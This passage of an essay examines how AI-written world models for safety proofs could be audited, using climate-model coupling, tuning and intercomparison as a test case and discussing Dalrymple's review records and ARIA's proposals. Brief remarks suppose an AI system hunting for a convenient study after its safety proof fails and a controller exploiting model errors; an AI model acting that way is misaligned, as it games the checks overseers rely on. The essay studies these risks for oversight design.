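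A true guarantee would make the monitor unnecessary, but a modular audit doesn't compare the whole model with the world, and the monitor does. The monitor is less helpful when things go wrong quickly. It has time to act if a fallen line is still out of service on the second day, but when demand jumps by 900 megawatts in five minutes, it may detect the error only as the power fails.

Ammann answers the complaint about short periods by proposing that engineers verify the AI system again before each new period. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the bound for an hour of twelve steps is 99.9 per cent. But repeating the proof every hour reduces the risk over a year only if somebody learns something about the model in between. She also describes a design in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then has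 to check only a couple of steps ahead. However, it uses the world model to calculate whether the simpler controller could recover, so if the model leaves out the repair crews, the calculation does too.

Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI system can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This seems right, but the AI system's knowledge might not take a form that people can read. And an AI system that wanted to cause harm would need to understand only the route to harm it meant to use, whereas the world model has to cover every route.

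The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Ammann thinks the approach suits only subjects with a solid scientific basis and little chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains, and she excludes chatbots. The lockdown model falls outside this range because it also has to predict how people behave in an epidemic.

Assume-guarantee reasoning can partly avoid this problem. The proof that demand stays between 28 and 40 gigawatts used nothing from the epidemic module, so it would still hold even if that module were badly wrong. Designers could construct other proofs the same way, using the well-understood modules and assuming wide ranges for everything else. The controller would then have to be more cautious, and somebody would still have to be sure that *a* never falls below 0.5.

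## Climate models as a test case

Climate scientists have been joining separately developed models since the late 1960s, so they have long experience of what happens when parts that are acceptable on their own are combined. A global climate model has components for the atmosphere, the ocean, the land and sea ice, each written by different specialists. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, observes that no individual on a development team fully knows what went into the model. Scientists can still judge these models, and they trust them for some purposes and not for others. Because people wrote nearly all of the code, in ordinary programming languages, the case is evidence about judging modular models but not about AI authors.

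### Components and couplers

Each component has its own equations, grid and time step. A program called a coupler passes heat, water and other quantities between the components. *Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* (2026) explains that couplers also synchronise the components and convert values from one grid to another without creating or losing anything. The ocean component, for example, needs wind, air pressure and heat from the atmosphere component before it can calculate currents and temperatures. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) says that these exchanges usually happen about once an hour.

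The components contain smaller submodels called parameterizations, which represent processes too small for the grid. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the typical distance between grid points in a global model as 25 to 300 kilometres. Most clouds are far smaller, so a parameterization might use a grid cell's humidity and temperature to estimate how much of the cell is cloudy.

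Climate models contain a lot of code. *The software architecture of climate models* (Alexander and Easterbrook, 2015) reports that the UK Met Office's model grew from 100,000 lines in 1993 to nearly a million by 2008. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) refers to several million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read a million lines once.

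Alexander and Easterbrook compared the source code of eight climate models and found that modelling centres had drawn the boundaries between components differently. In two of the American models, every component connects only to the coupler, so a team can easily swap in a different ocean component. The three large European models put the land inside the atmosphere component and sea ice inside the ocean component, which makes coupling simpler but less flexible. A third American model sends all exchanges between air and sea through its sea ice component, even in places that never have ice. The boundaries follow natural borders, such as the ocean's surface, and divisions between communities of experts. The processes that scientists most want to study often cross both kinds of boundary.

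### When the ocean met the atmosphere

Modellers test an ocean component alone by giving it winds, rainfall and heat based on observations, and an atmosphere component alone by giving it observed sea temperatures. Each component can do well in these tests but badly once its inputs come from the other.

Suppose a stretch of ocean in a climate model needs 100 watts of heat per square metre to stay at its observed temperature, but the atmosphere component supplies only 90. When the ocean and atmosphere components are joined, the sea cools. The colder sea then changes the winds and clouds above it, and over decades the model may drift into a climate unlike the real one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) noted that an imbalance much smaller than the accuracy of the observations was enough to cause such drift, and that errors in salinity were especially troublesome because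 no direct feedback corrects them.

From the late 1980s, many modellers dealt with drift by adding corrections called flux adjustments at the boundary. In the example, they would add the missing 10 watts to the heat entering the ocean. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 says that real adjustments were often as large as the model's own annual average fluxes, as if the atmosphere had supplied 50 watts and the modellers had added the other 50.

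The adjustments corresponded to no physical process and did not necessarily conserve heat or water. The IPCC objected that they disguised systematic errors and might distort how the model responded to greenhouse gases. It cited Marotzke and Stone, who had shown in 1995 that correcting a model's present-day surface climate does not necessarily correct the processes that control how the climate changes. The engineer who changed her rule to 32.8 + 7.2*a* had the same problem, since her repair worked only for the cases she had seen.

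There was also a case for the adjustments. Sea ice reflects sunlight, so a model with too little or too much of it will get part of the warming wrong. An adjusted model with realistic sea ice might therefore be better than an unadjusted model with unrealistic sea ice.

Better atmosphere and ocean components eventually made the corrections unnecessary in many models. By 2001 about half of the coupled models that the IPCC assessed did not use them. One was the Met Office's HadCM3, whose sea surface temperatures were mostly within 2°C of observations and remained stable for centuries. Its predecessor, HadCM2, came closer to the observed temperatures because it used flux adjustments that the modellers had chosen to minimise those errors. Even so, the IPCC counted physical self-consistency in favour of models without flux adjustments. Kuhn described this sort of choice between accuracy and consistency.

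Some scientists suspected that modellers who avoided flux adjustments had instead adjusted numbers inside the components. The 2007 report records their argument that this amounted to "an implicit flux adjustment".

### Tuning the whole

Climate modellers tune a model by choosing values for uncertain parameters so that the model matches selected observations. They do this in stages. A team may tune a parameterization by itself, then a whole component with observed inputs, and finally the coupled model. The last stage can change parameter values that a component's specialists had already accepted.

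Some tuning is hard to avoid because small errors have large effects. Averaged over the globe, the earth receives about 340 watts per square metre from the sun and loses almost as much to space. Hourdin and colleagues write that an error of one watt per square metre in this balance typically changes a coupled model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but scientists know that figure only to within several watts, so they cannot get the balance right from measurements of clouds alone.

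They therefore adjust parameters such as the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, fewer ice clouds remain, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Other common choices are how quickly cloud water turns to rain, how much surrounding air mixes into rising clouds, and how much sunlight snow and sea ice reflect. In a 2014 survey, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted parameters to obtain desired properties. Seventy per cent called the balance of energy at the top of the atmosphere a decisive target.

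More than one setting can meet these targets. Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues (2012), in *Tuning the climate of a global model*, tuned the Max Planck Institute's model in three different ways and considered all three versions plausible. The choice of tuning affected climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, less than they had expected. That is reassuring about one model. In general, though, errors in two components can cancel out in the tests but not in the forecast.

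A formula that Hourdin and colleagues use for gradual warming shows how this can happen:

Δ*T* ≈ *F* / (κ − λ)

*F* is the net heating of the planet, κ is the heat the deep ocean takes up per degree of warming, and −λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space per degree. In the two invented models below, polluting particles called aerosols offset part of the heating from greenhouse gases. κ − λ is in watts per square metre per degree, and all other quantities except temperatures are in watts per square metre.

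| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heating from greenhouse gases | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cooling from aerosols | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| κ − λ | 2.0 | 1.53 |
| Warming so far | 0.85°C | 0.85°C |
| Warming if greenhouse heating reaches 5.0 and the aerosols disappear | 2.5°C | 3.3°C |

The record of past warming cannot distinguish the models, although their projections of future warming differ by 0.8°C. Real models may have behaved somewhat like this. Jeffrey Kiehl found in 2007 that models with higher sensitivity tended to have weaker heating, so their simulations of past warming were more alike than they otherwise would have been. Later models showed the pattern less clearly, and other explanations are possible.

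A case from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, an American modelling centre, shows the pressure on specialists. Its CM3 model warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols cooled the planet strongly through their effect on clouds. The modellers found that they could fix this by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than observations supported. An expert on clouds would reject a value that somebody looking only at global temperature would welcome. The team ran these tests after it had finalised the model, and the released version kept the more realistic droplet size and still warmed too little.

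Centres disagree about whether twentieth-century warming is a legitimate tuning target. In the survey, 35 per cent rated it very important or decisive, and 30 per cent said they would not consider it during development. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015), in *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model to match 20th Century Warming*, openly described tuning the next Max Planck model to a sensitivity of about 3°C.

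Such openness had been unusual. The large model comparison behind the IPCC's 2013 report did not require centres to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as unglamorous engineering and feared that people who deny climate change would exploit it. A post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, urges centres to publish alternative tunings so that others can see how much the results depend on the choice of tuning.

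*A caveat note on tuning in the development of coupled climate models* argues, based on experiments with a simple climate model, that flux adjustments are more transparent than tuning and do not create compensating errors between submodels. The experiments were a pilot study, and they don't resolve the IPCC's concern about distorted responses. But an auditor can more easily question 10 watts of unexplained heat visible at an interface than a slight change to how a submodel represents ice crystals.

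### Can anyone trace an error to its module?

The philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to understand which parts of a climate model cause its successes and failures. They called its modularity "fuzzy" for two reasons. The components interact continuously while the model runs, so its behaviour is not a sum of separate results. Modellers also develop each new part to work with the existing ones, including kludges, which are untidy fixes that improve the model's performance at the time. Kludges become hard to remove once later parts depend on them.

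As evidence, they pointed to the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989 and aimed to trace differences between models to their submodels, but largely had to postpone that goal. In *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), Lenhard added that a simulation that starts out modular tends to become less so as people build and tune it.

O'Loughlin replies that scientists do trace errors. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a model became too warm when its developers gave it new data on emissions. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was how it simulated cloud formation, which depends on aerosols.

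In another case, from AMIP itself, Peter Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry for the results of 15 atmosphere models to make sense. For some models, the oceans would have to carry heat north across much of the southern hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected that clouds were the cause, replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones, and found that the calculated heat flow was then in the right direction.

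Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that clouds caused these errors only in combination with everything else. O'Loughlin thinks this reply would rule out any diagnosis, whatever the evidence. He explains AMIP's trouble differently. Its 31 groups had submitted models that differed in many ways, and the people who knew each model worked in different places. Earlier modellers had done better when they compared a few models and changed one thing at a time.

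The traced errors show that diagnosis is possible. They do not show that experts can catch errors when they approve modules separately, because in both cases the scientists started from a fault in the model's overall results. The American team also needed hundreds of runs of the connected model. Recent models whose climate sensitivity looks too high are a harder test. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) examines whether developers can repair them piece by piece, and calls finding the cause "no easy task".

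### Values in old modelling choices

Eric Winsberg argued in *Values and Uncertainties in the Predictions of Global Climate Models* (2012) that people who cannot fully separate a model's parts also cannot fully separate the priorities that shaped them. Modellers have limited time and computing power, so they decide which predictions matter most, and those decisions partly reflect what society cares about. The model then becomes more reliable for some questions than for others. Because thousands of such choices are embedded in code that people have built on for decades, Winsberg thought that scientists could not identify the influence of these choices and subtract it from the probabilities they give to policymakers.

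The survey of modelling centres supports the first part of this. Hourdin and colleagues report that groups concerned with Europe's climate may give more weight to the heat the North Atlantic carries, while others care more about the tropics. It is less clear whether these priorities are moral or merely practical. Wendy Parker objected in 2014 that convenience explains many modelling choices, and that rough estimates of uncertainty are less sensitive to those choices than precise probabilities are.

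Gregor Betz similarly argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements by hedging each claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for instance by giving a wide range or saying only that an outcome is possible. World models can also hedge by leaving some outcomes nondeterministic. But readers cannot tell from a wide range that the modellers never studied a region because nobody funded the work.

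Parker and Winsberg then argued in a joint paper, *Values and Evidence* (2018), that old priorities can influence even a scientist who only weighs evidence and makes no decisions, if she uses a model in place of background knowledge. They thought this was often infeasible to correct for, but unlikely to amount to wishful thinking, since caring about rainfall leads people to model rainfall more carefully, not to predict the rainfall they want. This seems right, and it means the problem is neglect more than bias towards a preferred answer. If designers build a grid model to protect the capital, it may predict rural blackouts poorly even if they wrote every line honestly.

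### How scientists judge the models anyway

Climate scientists judge models before they fully understand them. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), every group ran its atmosphere model with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, then submitted results in the same format. A successor, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), compares coupled models using standard experiments, such as raising carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year.

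The IPCC's 2007 report says that storing model results outside the modelling centres and having mostly independent groups analyse them increased confidence. RealClimate (2011) counted some 600 papers based on one CMIP archive, which was open to amateurs as well as scientists. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, a history by Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues, argues that this arrangement has also opened a gap between people who develop models and people who use them. An outsider can spot a strange result without knowing what in the model might have produced it.

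Researchers also compare the models with observations. Alexander and Easterbrook cite a study that combined errors in 14 variables into one score and found that this combined error had declined with each generation of models. Such scores are weaker evidence of a model's accuracy if modellers tuned it to the same observations. Matching twentieth-century warming is also weaker evidence, because modellers already knew how much warming had occurred when they built the model.

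Past climates are a more demanding test because they lie far outside the conditions of the last century. According to IPCC text reproduced on Fandom, scientists have tested models against the last thousand years, a period about 6,000 years ago, and the last ice age. They infer those climates from indirect evidence such as ice cores and sediments, so an error in the reconstruction may cause a mismatch.

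Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because modelling centres borrow code from one another. Several European models, for example, now use the same ocean component, NEMO. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperatures or rainfall, and found that models closely resembled each other if they came from the same institution or shared an atmosphere component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in a second *Climate model genealogy*, concluded that the newer models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation. Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, write that the problem worsened in the next generation.

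A standard statistical formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is only as good as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three.

Scientists can give related models less weight. In a scheme that Knutti and others published in 2017, a model counts for less the further it departs from observations and the more it resembles other models. Suppose two identical models predict 4°C of warming and an unrelated, equally accurate one predicts 2.5°C. A simple average gives 3.5°C, but counting the identical models as one gives 3.25°C. People still have to decide how similar models must be before they are discounted, since two models may agree simply because both are right.

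Kuma et al. note that several of the newest climate models predicted a much higher climate sensitivity than assessments based on many kinds of evidence, including the IPCC's. The IPCC preferred the wider evidence before anyone had found the faulty parameterization, much as OPERA's critics doubted its result before anyone had found the fault.

### Learned components

Researchers are now replacing some handwritten parameterizations with neural networks. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues did this for the processes that turn water vapour into cloud, rain, snow and ice. They trained the network on 12 days of a global simulation with a 5-kilometre grid, fine enough to represent large storms directly, and used it in a climate model with an 80-kilometre grid. One part of the network detects whether any of these processes is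 occurring in a grid cell, and the other predicts how fast temperature and the different forms of water will change.

An earlier version had predicted well in isolation, and an analysis of how it used its inputs had found its behaviour physically consistent. But the team had to change it fundamentally before it would run stably inside the climate model. They added rules against impossible results such as negative amounts of water. They also trained the network on more extreme cases, but had to limit how many, because too many made it predict extremes too often and destabilised the coupled model. Sarauer and colleagues conclude that good performance in isolation is not enough.

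The final version ran for ten simulated years and matched the observed climate about as well as the handwritten scheme, but no better. It removed two tuning parameters, which leaves fewer places for errors to offset one another. But a cloud physicist cannot read and question a network's weights the way they can a formula for falling ice. The network also learned from the output of a handwritten scheme running on a finer grid, so it may have learned that scheme's mistakes.

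In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) used a network for convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and obtained stable 20-year runs. In moist, unstable conditions where the network's confidence is low, their model mixes in the conventional scheme. This resembles the backup controller in Ammann's proposal, but it depends on the network's confidence being low when its predictions are unreliable.

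Language models have so far been used for the more modest task of translating climate code. Zhou, Hawkins and Gentine (2024), in *Proof-of-concept*, used GPT-4 to help translate a photosynthesis model from the older language Fortran into Python code that they describe as easy to read. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a larger translation, of the ocean model FESOM2 from Fortran to C and then to C++. In both cases, people had already decided on the science, and the translation could be compared with the original program. An AI system that writes a new model of a lockdown has to decide on the science itself and has no original program to compare its work with.

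Formal methods are still rare in climate modeling. Altuntas and colleagues used a program called a model checker to verify a bug fix in an ocean mixing scheme, and they propose a specification language suited to climate models. They say the usual check, in which experts compare results, is slow and subjective and depends on each scientist's interests. But they also note that parameterizations often have no independent right answer to check against, so someone still has to judge whether a specification describes real clouds.

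### What carries over to AI-built models

Tuning is the most direct warning from climate modelling for AI-built models. If an AI system assembles audited modules and then alters their numbers until the whole fits the data, the experts' approvals no longer apply to the final model. A formal language could make this easy to prevent, because the software could block any change to the 24 in 16 + 24*a* unless the engineer approves it, or allow only values within a range she has justified. Hourdin and colleagues recommend something similar for climate models, and describe history matching, which rules out unacceptable parameter values instead of searching for a single best one. Where the modules still don't fit the data, designers could put the correction in a separate, labelled module, as visible as a flux adjustment and open to the same criticism.

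The warning about shared code applies even more strongly to AI-built world models. Ten world models from one language model may be closely related even if they share no code, because the same training data shaped them all. That data probably also includes the historical records that auditors would like to test the world models against. Observations made after the developers have frozen the model are a safer test.

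Formal models could be much faster. A full climate model needs a supercomputer, whereas the lockdown model would run in a fraction of a second. At that speed, the 300 runs used to diagnose the overheated American model would be trivial, and software could change one module at a time and show experts the effect.

The climate community's accumulated experience is harder to reproduce. Alexander and Easterbrook found that each laboratory has a deep, mostly unwritten knowledge of its own model, acquired by building the model and watching it go wrong. O'Loughlin thinks this knowledge makes diagnosis possible. Nobody would have it for a model an AI system wrote last week, although fast experiments might help experts gain some of it. Climate scientists also have conservation laws and daily measurements from around the world, while much of the lockdown model concerns behaviour for which neither exists.

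The models also serve different purposes. Policymakers can weigh a range of climate projections against other evidence, so a model with errors of nearly 2°C in its sea temperatures can still be useful. A safety proof for a grid controller relies on one world model and may put the chance of a blackout below one in a million. Unlike the climate, the controller may also exploit the model's errors.

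## Ways of keeping disagreement and deference on the record

Climate modelling centres rarely had to document their tuning, so a later reader may know which value a team chose for a parameter but not who objected to it. If the developers of an AI-built model had their software store each expert's verdict and the reasons for it, people relying on the model could see which parts experts had examined, which they had accepted on trust, and where they still disagreed.

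### Review records in the Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple suggested a record of this kind before ARIA's programme began. Writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he sketched a plan in which AI systems would write most of a world model and people would review it. A version-control system would track the work. Programmers already use such systems, such as Git, to store every change to a program and who made it. Dalrymple's version would also store each part's review status, "where humans defer to each other and where they agree to disagree".

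The post says little more about these records. In 2024 Dalrymple added a note that his ARIA thesis had made the draft largely outdated. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), add some detail from their discussions with him. They compare the system to Git combined with Wikipedia's review process. The system would store approvals and disapprovals and log the discussions behind them. Each change would be small enough for one expert in the subject to understand fully.

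Recording deference is the most unusual part of the proposal. Suppose ten people approve a module, but only two have examined it and the other eight trust one of those two. An ordinary list would show ten approvals, while a record of deference would also show that only two people had examined the module. Hardwig argued that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Software could follow each chain and flag any that is circular, as when two people each approve a module because the other did.

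### One disputed edit

In the lockdown model, an infected person recovers after ten days on average and, early in a normal epidemic, infects 0.3 people a day. Each case therefore leads to about three others. Epidemiologists call this figure the basic reproduction number, *R*₀. Suppose an AI system reads a new contact-tracing study and proposes changing 0.3 to 0.2, which would lower *R*₀ to 2. With review records like Dalrymple's, the edit might go as follows:

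1. The AI system submits the change and cites the study. The software marks the change as unreviewed and lists every result that depends on it.
2. A field epidemiologist who worked on the study approves the change.
3. A serologist, who tests blood for signs of past infection, rejects it because contact tracing misses people without symptoms.
4. The grid engineer can't judge either argument. She records that she defers to the serologist on transmission.
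5. The two specialists discuss the study. They agree that a large blood survey would settle the question, but neither changes position in the meantime.

The disagreement matters for policy. If the field epidemiologist is right, a lockdown that halves activity stops infections from growing, but if the serologist is right, infections still grow by 5 per cent a day at first.

Under ordinary version control, somebody would have to choose one number for the main version of the model. The other side's objection would remain in the history, but it would have no effect on the safety proof.

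### What a merge can settle

ARIA's 2026 thesis proposes that people and AI agents work on separate copies of the model, called branches, and merge them later. Ordinary version control merges text and reports a conflict when two people have changed the same lines. Ammann wants the software to merge the model's formal structure instead, and to report which constraint a merge would violate.

Suppose the model requires a lockdown to start before infections reach half of hospital capacity. Hospitals can cope with 5 per cent of people being infected, and the lockdown starts at 1 per cent. Somebody raises the lockdown threshold to 2 per cent on one branch, and somebody cuts hospital capacity to 3 per cent on another. Each change is acceptable alone, but together they break the rule, because the lockdown would start at 2 per cent when half of capacity is only 1.5 per cent. A text merge would accept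 both changes if they were on different lines, while a merge of the kind Ammann describes would identify the broken rule.

She also wants the software to be able to refuse any change that comes without a proof. Any theorem in the database would then be true if the proof checker works and the axioms hold. But the disagreement over 0.2 versus 0.3 is about an axiom. Neither number contradicts the rest of the model, so no merge rule can settle the disagreement.

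The thesis would keep abandoned branches as well as successful ones in the model's provenance, the history of where its contents came from. This could be very useful to an auditor. If an AI system first tried a value of 0.3 in the model, failed to prove that its plan was safe, and then found a study that supported 0.2, the finished model would show only the study. The abandoned branch would show that the system began looking for a lower number after the proof failed.

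Ammann does not require the database to record who approved a change, who objected or who deferred. She does want people to be able to inspect the provenance of particular choices, so designers could add such a record. Without it, an auditor could trace the value 0.2 to an AI agent and a study but would not learn that a serologist had rejected it.

Formal models can also show what a disagreement is about. In April 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation summarised several COVID-19 models in ordinary language and compared their forecasts. *An algebraic framework for structured epidemic modelling* points out that such summaries do not allow a precise comparison of the models' structure, which people need to understand how assumptions affect results. *MEmilio* (2026) describes software that can run several types of epidemic model under matched assumptions, including those that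 simulate individuals and those that track whole populations. If two models still disagree when both use the same *R*₀, something other than *R*₀ must be causing the disagreement.

### A guarantee that holds for both sides

Once the specialists know what they disagree about, the designers can keep both versions. Kolly and Segerie expect Dalrymple's world model to be a collection of models, because the sciences contain competing theories. The safety guarantee would then have to hold for every model in the collection.

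Suppose officials want enough people to be immune that an outbreak shrinks. If a share *v* of the population is immune, each case leads to *R*₀(1 − *v*) others. The outbreak shrinks if this is less than one, so the immune share has to exceed

1 − 1/*R*₀

One research group estimates *R*₀ at 2, so it thinks 50 per cent is enough, while another estimates it at 3 and thinks the country needs 67 per cent. An official who averages the two estimates will use 2.5, which gives 60 per cent. The table shows how many new infections each case would cause.

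| Immune share | If *R*₀ is 2 | If *R*₀ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 67% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If the group that favours 3 is right, the outbreak still grows by a fifth with each round of infection at 60 per cent, and after ten rounds there would be about six times as many new cases per round. Neither group proposed 2.5, and a proof based on it would hide the possibility that worries one of them. Requiring the guarantee to hold for both groups' values raises the target to just over 67 per cent.

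Averaging the two numbers is also different from being unsure which is right. If officials gave each group an even chance, they would conclude that a plan for 60 per cent immunity has a 50 per cent chance of failing. That is more honest than using 2.5, but somebody has to justify the even chance. Dalrymple avoids this with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. A plan with an allowed risk of δ passes only if

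*P*(failure) ≤ δ for every *P* in the set

The set also contains every weighted mixture of its members. Including the mixtures doesn't change whether the plan passes, because a mixture's chance of failure always lies between those of the models it combines. The result therefore depends only on the least favourable model.

*Gaia Network*, a proposal to build Dalrymple's architecture gradually, would also let rival models of the same subject coexist, with users choosing whichever made the most accurate predictions for them. This is sensible for everyday forecasts, since a bad model would lose its users, but it is riskier for a safety guarantee. Two epidemic models can match the same records and still make different predictions, so users might drop the correct one before any evidence against the other appeared.

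### The price of including everyone

Satisfying both groups can take a lot of extra work. In a country of 60 million people, raising immunity from 50 to 67 per cent means immunising about 10 million more people, which is unnecessary if *R*₀ is 2.

The range of possible results widens quickly when a model has many disputed numbers. Suppose a forecast multiplies ten factors, and each could be up to 10 per cent too high or too low. The lowest possible result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 times the central value, and the highest is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over their ranges, the result would be within about 18 per cent of the central value roughly two times in three. A planner who covers every combination has to prepare for a range that is mostly very unlikely, but assuming independence to narrow it adds another claim that somebody would have to defend.

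Good records can reduce this problem without that assumption. Suppose one group thinks that five of the factors are 10 per cent high and the other five 10 per cent low, and a rival group thinks the opposite. They disagree about all ten, yet both arrive at 0.9⁵ × 1.1⁵, or about 0.95 times the central value. If the software stores only a range for each factor, the verifier has to consider combinations that nobody believes. Storing each group's numbers together as one model lets the verifier check just those two models. Both groups could be wrong, so designers may still want to leave a margin around each model.

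Somebody also has to decide whose dissent counts. If one person insists that *R*₀ is 15, the required immune share rises to 93 per cent, and that one estimate can make every plan fail. Longino would give people more weight for competence but not for power, and applying that standard takes judgement. A system can open the decision to criticism by recording who excluded the estimate and why.

In Dalrymple's original plan, people would vote, perhaps by weighted majority, on whether a proposed policy was ready to deploy. Voting is a reasonable way to decide which risks to accept, but it would be a bad way to settle the value of *R*₀, because a majority could remove from the proof the model that made the minority object.

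### Testing a learned model against published ones

Experts may not need to review every model if a machine-learned system already takes published science seriously. This is the idea behind level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. The system learns a probability distribution over many possible models. Given data *D*, the probability of a model *T* is

*P*(*T* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *T*) × *P*(*T*)

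A model gets a high probability if it makes the data likely and was already plausible before the data were considered. Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect neural networks to approximate them. People would test the system by checking whether it gave "sufficient credence" to models from the scientific literature.

They do not say how much probability is sufficient, which depends on the specification. If a plan's overall chance of failure is at most δ and the system gives one published model a probability of *w*, the plan's chance of failure under that model is at most δ/*w*. With a δ of one in a million and a *w* of 1 per cent, that limit is one in 10,000. If *w* is less than one in a million, the plan could be certain to fail under the published model and still pass. A minimum value for *w* would therefore limit the plan's chance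 of failure under every published model, though less strictly than a credal set would.

The test would raise some practical problems. If *R*₀ can take any value, each exact value has a probability of zero, so testers would have to ask about a range such as 1.9 to 2.1. A system that has read the literature might give a model a high probability because its paper is famous. Testers could check for this with models published after the system's training. They would also have to choose which published models deserve credence, since some are bad.

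*Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* proposes a related test, which is to train AI models on data from before the main COVID-19 variants and evaluate them on a period when Delta or Omicron dominated. It also proposes comparing the models' explanations of their predictions with established epidemiology. Such tests would catch some models that predict well for the wrong reasons. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe.

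A level-2 test uses the community's published conclusions but not the arguments behind them. It could show that a system treats both values of *R*₀ fairly, but not that the whole dispute depends on people without symptoms. An official would need to know this before ordering a blood survey.

### What people have tried with experts

In an early project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, researchers from the company Galois helped government officials adapt national epidemic models to local conditions. According to DARPA (2021), local planners used the results to evaluate which models best estimated the pandemic's effect on intensive-care beds and ventilators. The planners were using their own data to choose between rival models, which is close to what an auditor would do. DARPA doesn't report how often they chose well.

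A larger DARPA programme, ASKEM, followed. DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling* says that existing methods don't keep track of the inputs, assumptions and choices that go into a model. The programme's main tool, Terarium, extracts models from scientific papers and lets people compare, edit and combine them. According to DARPA's *Integrated HMI System*, it can also summarise each model's biases and limitations and check results against common-sense rules. *Terarium Highlighted in Science* (Crouch, 2025), written for the company that developed Terarium, says that the tool documents every decision, including scientific assumptions.

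These accounts describe what the tool can do but do not report how many errors experts found with it. *Evaluation Scenario 3*, a worked exercise from the programme, fits an epidemic model to test data and then to American records from the summer of 2021. It shows that software can estimate a model's parameters, but not that an epidemiologist would notice a wrong one. DARPA may have tested that elsewhere.

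Evidence from ARIA's programme is even thinner. Ammann's thesis lists CatColab, a tool in which several people can build a model together, as further reading but reports no trial of it with domain experts. HASH has worked with firms on pilots in chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains, but Vilkinsons doesn't describe their design or results. HASH's database keeps provenance and several kinds of date. This kind of database can record both when a fact was true and when somebody entered it, so an auditor could reconstruct what an expert knew when she approved a module.

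ARIA has also invited social scientists and others to study how people should govern such models. The questions include how to combine different people's attitudes to risk into a specification, possibly by formal bargaining, how a regulator could trust a proof that somebody else produced, and how people could contest decisions once the tools are in use. The thesis sets out these questions without reporting findings. Bargaining suits goals much better than facts. Two groups that want different levels of risk can reasonably meet halfway, but if they do the same with their estimates of *R*₀, the resulting 2.5 need not be accurate.

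In an older plan, from 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, proposed that the first version of a world model could simply be a council of experts who write down what they expect each policy to do. Software might help them work out their probabilities by offering them a series of bets. The plan includes no results, but this version would take few resources to test.

In a good trial, researchers would plant errors in the modules and connections of an AI-written model and give it to experts in its subject to review. Half the experts would see who had approved, disputed or deferred on each part, and half would not. The researchers could compare how many errors each group found. None of the accounts from DARPA, ARIA or HASH describes an experiment like this.

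### When a signature replaces thought

A record of approvals might even make reviewers less careful. An engineer who sees that three colleagues have approved a module may skim it and approve it too, so the next reader sees four approvals. Organisations can also start to treat the signature as the goal. Ariane 5's partners agreed to leave a variable unprotected, but the assumption behind that decision was still false.

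Dalrymple is more hopeful. In the discussion below his 2022 post, a commenter suggested that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He replied that Google's code is highly reliable and that at least three human reviewers have checked each of its several billion lines. This is good evidence that an organisation can run reviews on a huge scale, but weaker evidence that reviewers would catch errors in a world model, because Google can also find errors by testing its code and watching it fail in use.

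Designers could hide earlier verdicts from each reviewer until she has given her own. They could also slip known errors into the changes she reviews. If she caught six out of ten, readers of the record would know roughly how much to trust her approval to rule out errors of that kind.

Some knowledge is difficult to record. Climate modellers know things about their own models that they have never written down, and the physicists who disbelieved Lord Rayleigh could find no fault in his experiments. A form that requires grounds for every objection will exclude objections like theirs. The system should therefore accept "I don't believe this" as an entry, even though it is less useful to others than a reason.

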